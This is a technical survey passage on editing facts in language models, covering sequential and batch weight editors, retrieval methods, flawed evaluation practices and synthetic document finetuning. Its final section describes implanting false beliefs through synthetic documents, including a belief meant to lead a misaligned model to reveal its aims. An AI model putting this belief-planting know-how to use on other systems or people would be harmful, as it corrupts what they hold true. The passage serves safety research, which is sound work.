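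$$W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^\top P\,\big(K_{1:t}K_{1:t}^\top P + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

The product $K_{1:t}K_{1:t}^\top$ makes it costly to disturb the keys of earlier edits, and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

The guarantee requires an exact null space, which exists only if the preserved keys have zero component along some directions. Keys from a large sample of text usually have at least a small component along every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats the directions with very small components as part of the null space, which makes the protection approximate.

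### Editors that learn, store or retrieve

MEND, the trained editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the ordinary finetuning gradient. For one example, a layer's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. MEND passes these vectors through a small trained network and builds the weight change from the result. MEND fails within ten edits, probably because the network learned to edit the original model, whose weights have changed by then.

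Other editors add memory and leave the original weights alone. GRACE stores an activation from one layer as a key, together with a replacement value. When a later input produces a similar activation, GRACE substitutes the stored value. WISE trains new facts into a separate side memory, and a router sends each question to either the original weights or the side memory.

SCR (selective contextual reasoning) stores new facts as text. It retrieves entries that resemble the question, selects the relevant ones and places them in the prompt. Fei, Shi and co-workers (2025) present NeuralDB, a neural key-value database, as scaling to 100,000 facts. Such stores keep each fact as a separate entry, so a new fact needn't overwrite an old one, but the system has to find the right entry for each question.

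### Reproducing the batch solution one edit at a time

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared sequential and batch editing in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, sequential editing with MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, and the model lost both the new facts and its ability to classify the sentiment of a sentence. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. The same weights can therefore hold that many facts, so making the edits in sequence must cause much of the damage.

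They then derived a sequential update that gives the batch answer at every step. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix and $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ the output that edit $i$ must add to it. MEMIT's batch solution for the first $j$ edits, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on new and old facts, is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$, where

$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^\top + \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^\top .$$

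A new edit with key $k$ and residual $r$ adds $\lambda_1kk^\top$ to $A_j$ and $\lambda_1rk^\top$ to $B_j$. Since $B_j = \Delta_jA_j = \Delta_j(A_{j+1} - \lambda_1kk^\top)$, the next batch solution is

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The term $\Delta_jk$ is what earlier edits have added to the output for the new key. Subtracting it means the new edit supplies only what is missing. AlphaEdit's usual update protects the earlier keys through its inverse matrix but, as Liu and colleagues formulate it, lacks this subtraction. They derive a corrected version for AlphaEdit too. The editor must compute all keys and targets with the original model, so it has to keep a copy of the original matrices, which takes about 1 gigabyte for five layers of LLaMA3, but it doesn't need to store the individual edits.

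The paper also bounds how fast the weights can grow. Let $C_r$ and $C_k$ be the largest sizes of a residual and a key, $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, and $\alpha$ a lower limit on how much the keys vary in any direction. The last column of the table covers the simplest case, in which the matrix is a single number, every key and the penalty on old knowledge equal 1, and every edit requires the same extra output $r$.

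| Type of editor | Largest possible growth after $t$ edits | Simplest case, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits (sequential MEMIT) | $C_r\,t\,/\,(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ | $5{,}000\,r$ |
| Protects earlier keys (AlphaEdit) | $(C_rC_k/\alpha)(1+\log t)$ | $8.8\,r$ |
| Matches the batch solution | $C_rC_k/\alpha$ | $1.0\,r$ |

All 10,000 edits have the same target, so the correct total change is $r$. The first editor adds half of $r$ at every edit, even after the total has passed $r$. The second adds $r/(s+1)$ at edit $s$, so its steps shrink, but their sum still grows like a logarithm. The third stops once the output is right.

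Editors such as RECT and PRUNE trim each update after computing it. They have the same growth rate as the method they trim, and in the experiments they delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The growth bounds are worst cases and assume that keys and residuals stay below fixed limits. Keys and residuals grow with the weights, so near collapse they exceed these limits and the measured growth accelerates sharply.

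On Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT held up well. Its reliability on CounterFact fell from 98.8 percent after 1,000 edits to 91.3 percent after 10,000. Over the same span, the edited model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. Generality was mediocre throughout, falling from 54 percent early on to 49 percent at the end. The weights still grew, with the norm of the most affected layer rising from 170 to 212, which is consistent with a constant upper bound.

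The exact equivalence with batch editing holds only for one layer, or for several layers edited independently. In MEMIT's scheme, a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next, which breaks the equivalence, although a version that recomputed its targets with the current model scored slightly above batch editing on CounterFact reliability, 93.8 against 92.1 percent. Rounding can also make the results differ. The fastest implementation updates the inverse matrix recursively and finished 10,000 edits in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT. In a test at ordinary 32-bit precision, however, it reached only 81.2 percent reliability, compared with 91.3 for the batch solution. Recomputing the change from the original weights at each step removed the gap but gives up the faster recursive update.

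Liu and colleagues also compared the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit with methods that leave the weights unchanged, after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. One of these methods, IKE, prompts the model with worked examples.

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Inference time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 0.62 |
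| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 |

GRACE reproduces nearly every edit but rarely applies an edit when the question is reworded. Locality scores are low even for SERAC and GRACE, which leave the original weights unchanged and both score 21.6. A score of 20.8 therefore indicates almost no damage.

### Weak directions in the representation

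Ren and colleagues offer a more pessimistic explanation, which locates the problem in the model's representations and would apply to any method that changes weights. They collect a layer's representations for $n$ inputs and find the principal directions $u_k$ along which these vary, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the signal along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit moves a representation by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

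$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

A shift of fixed size is therefore much larger relative to $\sigma_k$ where $\sigma_k$ is small. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values run from about 4,922 down to 0.00004, so the same shift is over 100 million times larger relative to the weakest direction than to the strongest. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues argue that the distortion spreads through later layers and eventually disrupts unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

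The argument depends on three assumptions. The representation must be "dimensionally collapsed", meaning that it has very weak directions. Each edit must be small enough for a linear approximation. The principal directions must also stay roughly fixed, but the researchers found that this holds only briefly because the weak ones drift quickly under repeated editing. They present the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and don't assume that the weak directions carry anything meaningful.

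That last point leaves a gap in the argument, because a large relative change in a direction the model ignores would do no harm. Their measurements also suggest that $R_k$ measures damage poorly. After one edit to the DeepSeek model, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions at most of the layers they examined, and its averages for ROME and AlphaEdit were almost identical. Yet ROME cut the model's score on unrelated questions from 15.5 to 3.0 percent, while AlphaEdit cut it only to 13.5 percent.

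Over longer sequences, greater distortion correlated with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but the correlation for AlphaEdit was weak and not significant (−0.20). Even the strong correlations don't show that distortion causes failure, because both can increase with the number of edits.

AlphaEdit's projection restricts which inputs trigger a change but not the direction in which the output changes, so it doesn't address this mechanism. If weak output directions were the main cause of collapse, AlphaEdit shouldn't last so much longer than MEMIT.

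### Retrieval against the weight editors

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Ren and colleagues let each model write its answer freely and used a second language model to judge whether it matched the correct one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the zsRE edits, more than 1,000 in sequence.

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
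|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT and MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

SCR beat every weight editor on all four measures. AlphaEdit's locality of 8.4 percent is low partly because the unedited model scores only 14.3. The test evidently counts correct answers to unrelated questions, since the unedited model would score 100 if the test measured agreement with its own answers. AlphaEdit therefore lost about two fifths of those correct answers. The loss was heavier on ELKEN, a dataset of events that each change several facts, where locality fell from 57 to 20 percent with AlphaEdit but only to 51 with SCR.

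Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, score the unedited model at 100 percent. On that scale, AlphaEdit preserved 38 percent of answers to unrelated zsRE questions and 53 percent on CounterFact. Their system, LightEdit, preserved 99.7 and 97.8 percent. LightEdit retrieves facts as SCR does, uses a classifier to discard irrelevant ones, and lowers the probability of the first token of the outdated answer. If the classifier finds nothing relevant, the original model answers as usual.

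SCR's lead calls for some caution, partly because its three creators are among the researchers who ran the comparison. AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings, and the researchers couldn't get it to work on Llama-2 or Mistral. WISE scored 2.8 percent for reliability in this comparison but 97.2 percent in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which used a different dataset and scoring method. The scoring method alone can make a large difference. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's reliability on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, was 91 percent when the test supplied the earlier words of the correct answer and 60 percent when the model had to write the answer itself.

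### How much of the damage is avoidable

Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, though they allow that better regularisation might help. They tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which Liu and colleagues predict will deteriorate, but none of the newer batch-equivalent editors. In Ren and colleagues' own mathematics tests, 100 edits with AlphaEdit barely harmed the reasoning model, whose score fell from 53.5 to 53.1 percent.

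Other weight-editing methods can make many more edits in sequence. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a step they call lifelong normalisation, which several durable editors share. For each edit, the editor takes the input to a layer and the gradient at its output. It subtracts their running averages over all edits so far, divides by their running spreads, and then solves a penalised least-squares problem for the weight change. Subtracting the average removes the push common to all edits, so successive updates no longer accumulate in one direction. They become nearly perpendicular to each other and stay limited in size.

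The running averages improve as the editor processes more edits. Ma and colleagues found that later edits worked better when the editor had first processed the earlier ones than when it started halfway through, the opposite of the usual pattern. Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore starts with some warm-up edits, and it also corrects for correlations between the gradient's components. They tested it on WikiBigEdit, a large benchmark built from changes to Wikidata, applying 100 edits at a time. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct include UltraEdit, the earlier editor on which StableEdit builds.

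| Editor | Edits | Edit prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT | 17,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 20.2 |
| UltraEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| StableEdit | 17,000 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 45.2 |
| UltraEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| StableEdit | 500,000 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |

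After half a million edits with StableEdit, the score on the edit prompts had fallen by about nine points, but the model remained usable. Its score on unrelated questions rose above the unedited model's, perhaps because the edits also taught it the style of answer the benchmark expects. That score is therefore not evidence that the model's other answers stayed the same.

AlphaEdit still worked after 17,000 edits here but failed after about 2,000 in tests by Liu and colleagues, who made one edit at a time. With 100 edits per step, 17,000 facts need only 170 updates, so the number of updates may matter more than the number of facts. Results also depend on the data. After 20,000 edits to the same model, AlphaEdit scored 86 percent on zsRE but 6 percent on FEVER, a set of factual claims.

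The theory behind normalisation assumes that all edits come from one unchanging distribution and that the gradients drift less and less over time, but real news may shift from elections one month to sport the next. A warm-up on medical facts still worked almost as well as one on matching data. Ma and colleagues describe the result of removing normalisation from StableEdit as a collapse, but on Mistral-7B the editor had apparently stopped making effective edits, since the scores almost exactly match those of the unedited model.

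These results suggest that collapse is not inherent in weight editing. Liu and colleagues prevented it by changing only how edits accumulate, while keeping the same editing objective. Ma and colleagues achieved similar stability with a different method. Jung, Son and Lim's GLIME, a third example, rehearses a few earlier edits while learning each new one and keeps new updates perpendicular to old ones. When the MQuAKE edits were made one at a time, GLIME produced the new answer in free writing 83 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for AlphaEdit.

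Edited models also use the new facts poorly, a separate problem that better update rules have hardly reduced. In tests by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit's portability was only 10 percent after a single edit, before any damage could accumulate. GLIME answered 18 percent of multi-step questions correctly. StableEdit raised Mistral's score on WikiBigEdit's reasoning questions from about 30 to 37 percent, while the score on the edit prompts themselves rose by 40 points. Retrieval has a clear advantage because the model can read the new fact while it reasons. None of these papers compares SCR with a batch-equivalent or normalised editor when the model writes freely, which would be the fairest test of the two approaches.

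### Editing time and inference time

With a retrieval method such as SCR, adding a fact only means storing a line of text, but every question then requires a search and often a longer prompt. A weight editor does its computation when the edit is made, so the edited model answers as fast as the original. Ren and colleagues found no method that was efficient at both updating and answering.

Newer editors have narrowed that gap. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues measured 6.02 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit, 1.12 for MEND, 0.10 for StableEdit and 0.07 for UltraEdit. At those rates, editing 10,000 facts takes almost 17 hours with AlphaEdit and about 17 minutes with StableEdit. Liu and colleagues found that prompting with IKE took 0.96 seconds longer per question than running the edited model. Combining these figures gives only a rough estimate because they come from different experiments,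 but the time saved on answers would make up for AlphaEdit's editing time after some 63,000 questions and StableEdit's after about 1,000. A busy service would pass either number quickly, so its stronger reason to use retrieval is the quality of the answers.

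## Testing whether an edited model draws the consequences of a new fact

In October 2022, Rishi Sunak replaced Liz Truss as British prime minister. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of edited models, uses this change as its opening example. An editor could write the new fact into an older model with the prompt "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". A model that draws the consequences of the edit would also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister, although the edit doesn't mention a marriage.

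Portability scores combine several such inferences in one number, and they were low for every weight editor that Ren and colleagues tested. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) separates the inferences into six kinds, five of which apply to the Sunak edit.

| Kind of test | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
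| Logical generalisation | What office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Prime minister |
| Composition with a fact about the new answer | Who is married to the UK's prime minister? | Akshata Murty |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | Who is prime minister of the country where Stonehenge is? | Rishi Sunak |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Rishi Sunak |
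| Other relations of the subject | What is the capital of the UK? | London, as before |

The sixth kind of test, preservation, covers relations that can have several answers at once. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister. The logical tests also cover the old answer, so the model should no longer describe Truss as prime minister.

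### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues turned these six kinds into a benchmark called RippleEdits. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Of the 4,000 edits they describe, 2,000 are true facts recently added to Wikidata. The others are false, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about popular ones. They wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, then used them to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit automatically. They counted a question only if the edit had worked and the model had answered the question correctly beforehand, so that a model wouldn't lose points for facts it lacked before the edit.

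ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct. They got at least 87 percent right in every setting when the test used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. On GPT-J, ROME passed 54 percent of the logical tests for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on a popular subject. Simply starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored 29 points higher than ROME on the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model.

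In a sample of 200 failures on LLaMA after ROME edits, the model declined to answer in 45 percent of cases, for example by calling the matter a mystery. It repeated the old answer in about a fifth and gave some other wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. So the edits had usually disturbed the related facts without correcting them.

RippleEdits scores are hard to compare across methods because each method's average covers only the edits it made successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied 100 RippleEdits edits, and between 18 and 99 of them succeeded, depending on the condition. A weak method may therefore be scored only on the easier edits.

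### MQuAKE and its corrections

MQuAKE tests longer inferences. Each case is a question that takes two to four facts to answer, at least one of which an edit has changed. The benchmark has 9,171 cases that use false facts and 1,868 that use real changes over time. Edited models often failed these questions even when they could state the new fact.

ROME's design may explain some of these failures, but not all of them. ROME attaches the new value to the subject's name, and the question about Stonehenge never mentions the United Kingdom. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores two-step questions separately according to whether the edited fact comes first or second. On GPT-2, however, Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored only 38 percent whether or not the question named the edited subject.

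Many of MQuAKE's answers were also wrong. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the 3,000-case subset that most researchers use and found that cases interfere with each other. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another asks a question that depends on his citizenship and expects an answer based on his real one. An editor that applies the first edit correctly is then marked wrong on the second case. When all 3,000 cases were edited together, 998 conflicted with another case in this way. When only 100 were edited, the edits invalidated the expected answers of 2,013 unedited cases. Most earlier studies tested only edited cases, so they avoided this second problem but could not detect an editor that damaged the model's other answers.

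In 672 cases, the question also left out a step. One case should have asked about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings of its question asked about Mohler's own religion. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the questions, and they removed duplicates and direct contradictions, such as edits that made Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang in one case and Fiat in another. Conflicts between cases mostly cast doubt on results from large batches, because they don't arise when researchers edit and test one case at a time.

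It is not entirely clear which cases a method may train on. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes the 3,000 cases as having no overlap with the full set, but Zhong and colleagues include them in it. If Zhong and colleagues are right, a method trained on the full set has already seen its test questions.

### Teacher forcing and the "mirage"

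Even the high scores for recalling the edit itself were inflated. Many researchers graded edited models by teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The grader feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks at each step whether the model would have predicted the next token. Suppose the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have begun with "Illinois". The grader marks the first word wrong, then supplies "Massachusetts". The model can now complete the familiar name and get three words out of four right, even though it would have answered incorrectly on its own.

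Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of grading with the way researchers normally test question answering in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Their benchmark, QAEdit, draws on three standard question sets, and they edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. This is closer to practical use than most editing tests, which replace true answers with false ones. When six editing methods were each applied to Llama-2-7b-chat, one edit at a time, the model answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96 percent. Changing only the grading caused a similar drop on the older zsRE dataset, where the average over three models fell from 95.6 to 43.8 percent, so QAEdit's questions weren't the main cause.

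The researchers also changed the grading one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above.

| Grading | Finetuning (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | GRACE (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing on the bare question | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
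| The model writes the answer itself | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the drop. For every method except GRACE, the largest loss came in the last row. In the earlier rows, the grader cut each response to the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever the model wrote next. An edited model might name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then keep repeating his name, or add a false statement. The grading in the last row is arguably harsh on answers that start correctly and then only repeat themselves, since a reader could still use them. GRACE's failure is more basic, because a few words of instruction before the question stopped most of its edits from taking effect.

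Jung and colleagues now treat free generation as a core measure, and several of the newer comparisons of sequential editors use it too.

### What locality tests measure

Locality scores have a related flaw, because many tests compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from the dataset instead of with the original model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed with the reference answers on only 33 percent of them. The other questions therefore test whether editing preserved knowledge that the model never had.

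The score under teacher forcing hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer. The unedited model predicted 40.6 percent of the answer tokens on questions where it agreed with the dataset, and 37.6 percent where it didn't. Requiring an exact match is no better, because the model reproduced the reference wording in only 0.5 percent of the cases where it agreed. It may have written "MIT", for example, where the dataset has the full name. CounterFact compares the old and new answers, so it misses any change that doesn't favour that particular new answer.

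Liu and colleagues propose dispensing with reference answers. For an unrelated question $q$, the simplest version of their measure compares the probabilities that the original model $f_\theta$ and the edited model $f_{\theta^*}$ assign to the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

The result is zero if the edit changed nothing and rises gradually with the size of the change. Such measures tracked the strength of an editor's locality penalty much more closely than the existing scores did. This is reasonable evidence for them, but it is not surprising, because the penalty also keeps the edited model close to the original.

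### Surface compliance and superficial editing

An edited model may generate the new answer to an open question but not choose it over the old one when offered both. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three editors, including RLEdit, which learns its weight changes by reinforcement learning. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then gave the model a multiple-choice question about each fact. The options were the model's original answer and the new one, and some versions added "uncertain". The researchers call it surface compliance when the model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it.

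| Editor | New answer under teacher forcing (%) | New answer in free writing (%) | Chooses new answer (%) | Chooses it after reading support for the old one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The gap between writing and choosing implies surface compliance in at least 30 percent of RLEdit's edits. AlphaEdit has no such gap overall, so surface compliance isn't common to all weight editing. But its edits were fragile. When the prompt included text supporting the original answer, the edited model chose the new answer even less often than the unedited model did. And after Gu and colleagues overwrote the new facts with false ones and then edited the new facts back in, the model chose the new facts only 57 percent of the time.

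Gu and colleagues interpret the multiple-choice test as showing whether an edit has changed the model's underlying memory. A more cautious reading is that some edits don't carry over to a new format. RLEdit and UltraEdit make certain words more likely after a question, whereas the answer to the test is a letter. The results also come from a single dataset and models with at most eight billion weights. Belief-depth tests, used on facts implanted through synthetic documents, cover a wider range of situations.

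Mentioning the old answer can be enough to make an edited model return to it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In one of its examples, an edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answers "Joe Biden" if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. The researchers tested three kinds of opening text on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit had a perfect reliability score, but the old answer returned in 73 percent of cases after a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, 68 percent after the old answer was repeated, and 35 percent after a question like the one about Biden. These figures don't show how often edits fail in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which the old answer had already returned.

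To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the opening text and swapped activations between the two runs, much as in causal tracing. In the early layers, the opening text weakened the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token. In later layers, certain attention heads brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. This explanation is plausible for editors like ROME, which rewrite feed-forward blocks and leave attention unchanged. Some of the effect may be copying, though, since language models tend to repeat names that appear in the prompt.

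### Models that reason about images

Newer models often write out their reasoning before answering, which gives an edit more chances to fail. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests edits on Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images. One edit changes the model to identify the central library of Mexico's national university, UNAM, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit gets a nearly perfect score under teacher forcing, which skips the model's reasoning. When the model generates its own reasoning, it correctly identifies the library in the photograph and does not give the edited answer.

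An edit counted as successful only if the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the new fact. For WISE, the gap between this score and the score under teacher forcing reached 99 points on images that contradicted the edit. Finetuning and WISE also broke the format that separates reasoning from answer, leaving no valid responses. Prompting with IKE preserved the format in 86 percent of responses, but its success rate on rephrased image questions fell from 57 percent on ordinary images to 11 percent on images that contradicted the edit.

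The broken format is clearly damage, but the rejection is harder to judge, because someone who sees a famous building with a false label has good reason to trust the picture. CRANE, the researchers' own system, retrieves edits from a store and trains the model to prioritize them over the image. It succeeds on 97 percent of the contradictory cases, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on who can add entries to the store.

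### Does a new fact determine what else should change?

All these tests assume that a correct answer exists for each related question. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues question that assumption by comparing editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should respond to new information. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

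1. An edit supplies a single fact, which the model should accept while keeping its beliefs consistent.
2. There is often more than one way to make the old beliefs consistent with the new fact.
3. Choosing between them requires background beliefs about how likely each possibility is.
4. The edit doesn't supply those background beliefs, and the people who write tests don't check which ones the model has.

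So the edit alone often doesn't determine the correct answers to related questions. One of their examples is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to Obama being American and 0.98 to Trudeau being Canadian, treats the two questions as independent, and considers only these two countries. Before the edit, it gives "both American" a probability of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 and "both Canadian" 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. After an edit adds the fact that they are compatriots, the probability that both are American should be 0.67. If the model had instead assigned 0.995 to Trudeau being Canadian, the same calculation would give 0.33, and "both Canadian" would be the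 more probable answer. No editing benchmark measures this difference in the model's initial confidence.

RippleEdits contains a similar ambiguity. Cohen and colleagues give the example that adding a sibling for Prince should leave his mother unchanged. They also describe a rule that gives a person the same mother as a newly added sibling. Either way, the siblings share a mother, but the example requires the new sibling's mother to change, while the rule requires Prince's to change.

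The argument is weaker for edits that report real events. Sunak's marriage doesn't depend on his office, so the question about the prime minister's spouse has one right answer, and a test may fairly require it. Sunak also kept Jeremy Hunt as chancellor, but no one could infer this from the new prime minister's name alone, so a test can't fairly require it of a model given only that edit.

One reply is to include background in the edit, such as that Obama had become a Canadian citizen, or the source and date of the new fact. This settles many cases, but the editor has to anticipate which questions will matter, and most editing methods accept only a prompt and an answer.

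Hase and colleagues try another solution, which is to specify the probabilities. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about an artificial world based on Wikidata. In this world, some facts make others more likely, as when a person's place of education affects their occupation. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same sentences, calculates what a rational reader should believe after an edit:

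$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

Each edit counts as a set number of new observations, which makes the strength of the evidence explicit. In one case, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer in this way, the edited model gave the edited fact every time but got the second answer right only 1 percent of the time.

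Underdetermined answers can't explain all the failures, because the correct answer in this experiment was known exactly. It used one simple editing method, a rank-one form of finetuning, on a model that didn't handle words such as "not" coherently even before editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also gave the statistical model the true list of which facts depend on which, and no one has such a list for the facts in an ordinary language model.

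## Implanting facts by training on synthetic documents

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents in which a claim is true, and researchers train the model they want to edit on these documents as though they were ordinary web text. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F, the documents can cover recipes, oven design and kitchen safety, so the edit includes many of the claim's consequences. A single sentence stating the claim doesn't specify what else should change, which is the problem Hase and colleagues raised.

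Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tested the method mainly on falsehoods, for use in safety research. A developer might replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with harmless errors, or implant a belief that leads a misaligned model (one with aims its developers don't want) to reveal that it is misaligned. The cake claim is one of their false examples, since the usual temperature is 350°F. They use "belief" loosely to mean behaviour that fits a claim in a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in a deeper sense.

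### From one description to 40,000 documents

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting background and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the context could state whether the year would still have the same length.
2. A language model lists the key facts in this description. For each one, it thinks of types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks or news articles, then develops specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
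3. The model criticises and revises each document to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
4. The researchers finetune the target model on the documents.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs. In a June 2025 correction, they reported that a bug had kept the model writing the first drafts from receiving the universe context. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

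Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied which features of the documents matter. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. Using more prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none.

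Variety is hard to maintain at this scale. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that their synthetic data at Apollo Research, a safety lab, once contained 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen". They now give the writing model a list of things to avoid and a supply of random names.

### Training with low-rank adapters

Slocum and colleagues mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document and exclude it from the training loss. For a document with tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_T$, of which the first $m$ are the marker, the loss is

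$$L = -\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

The model learns to write about 450°F ovens after the marker, which makes it less likely to mention them in other contexts. In terms of the general editing objective, the synthetic documents provide the target, and the web pages replace the penalty for changes elsewhere. But the loss doesn't directly compare the finetuned model with the original.

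The researchers don't adjust the original weights. They train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. Apart from a fixed scaling factor,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

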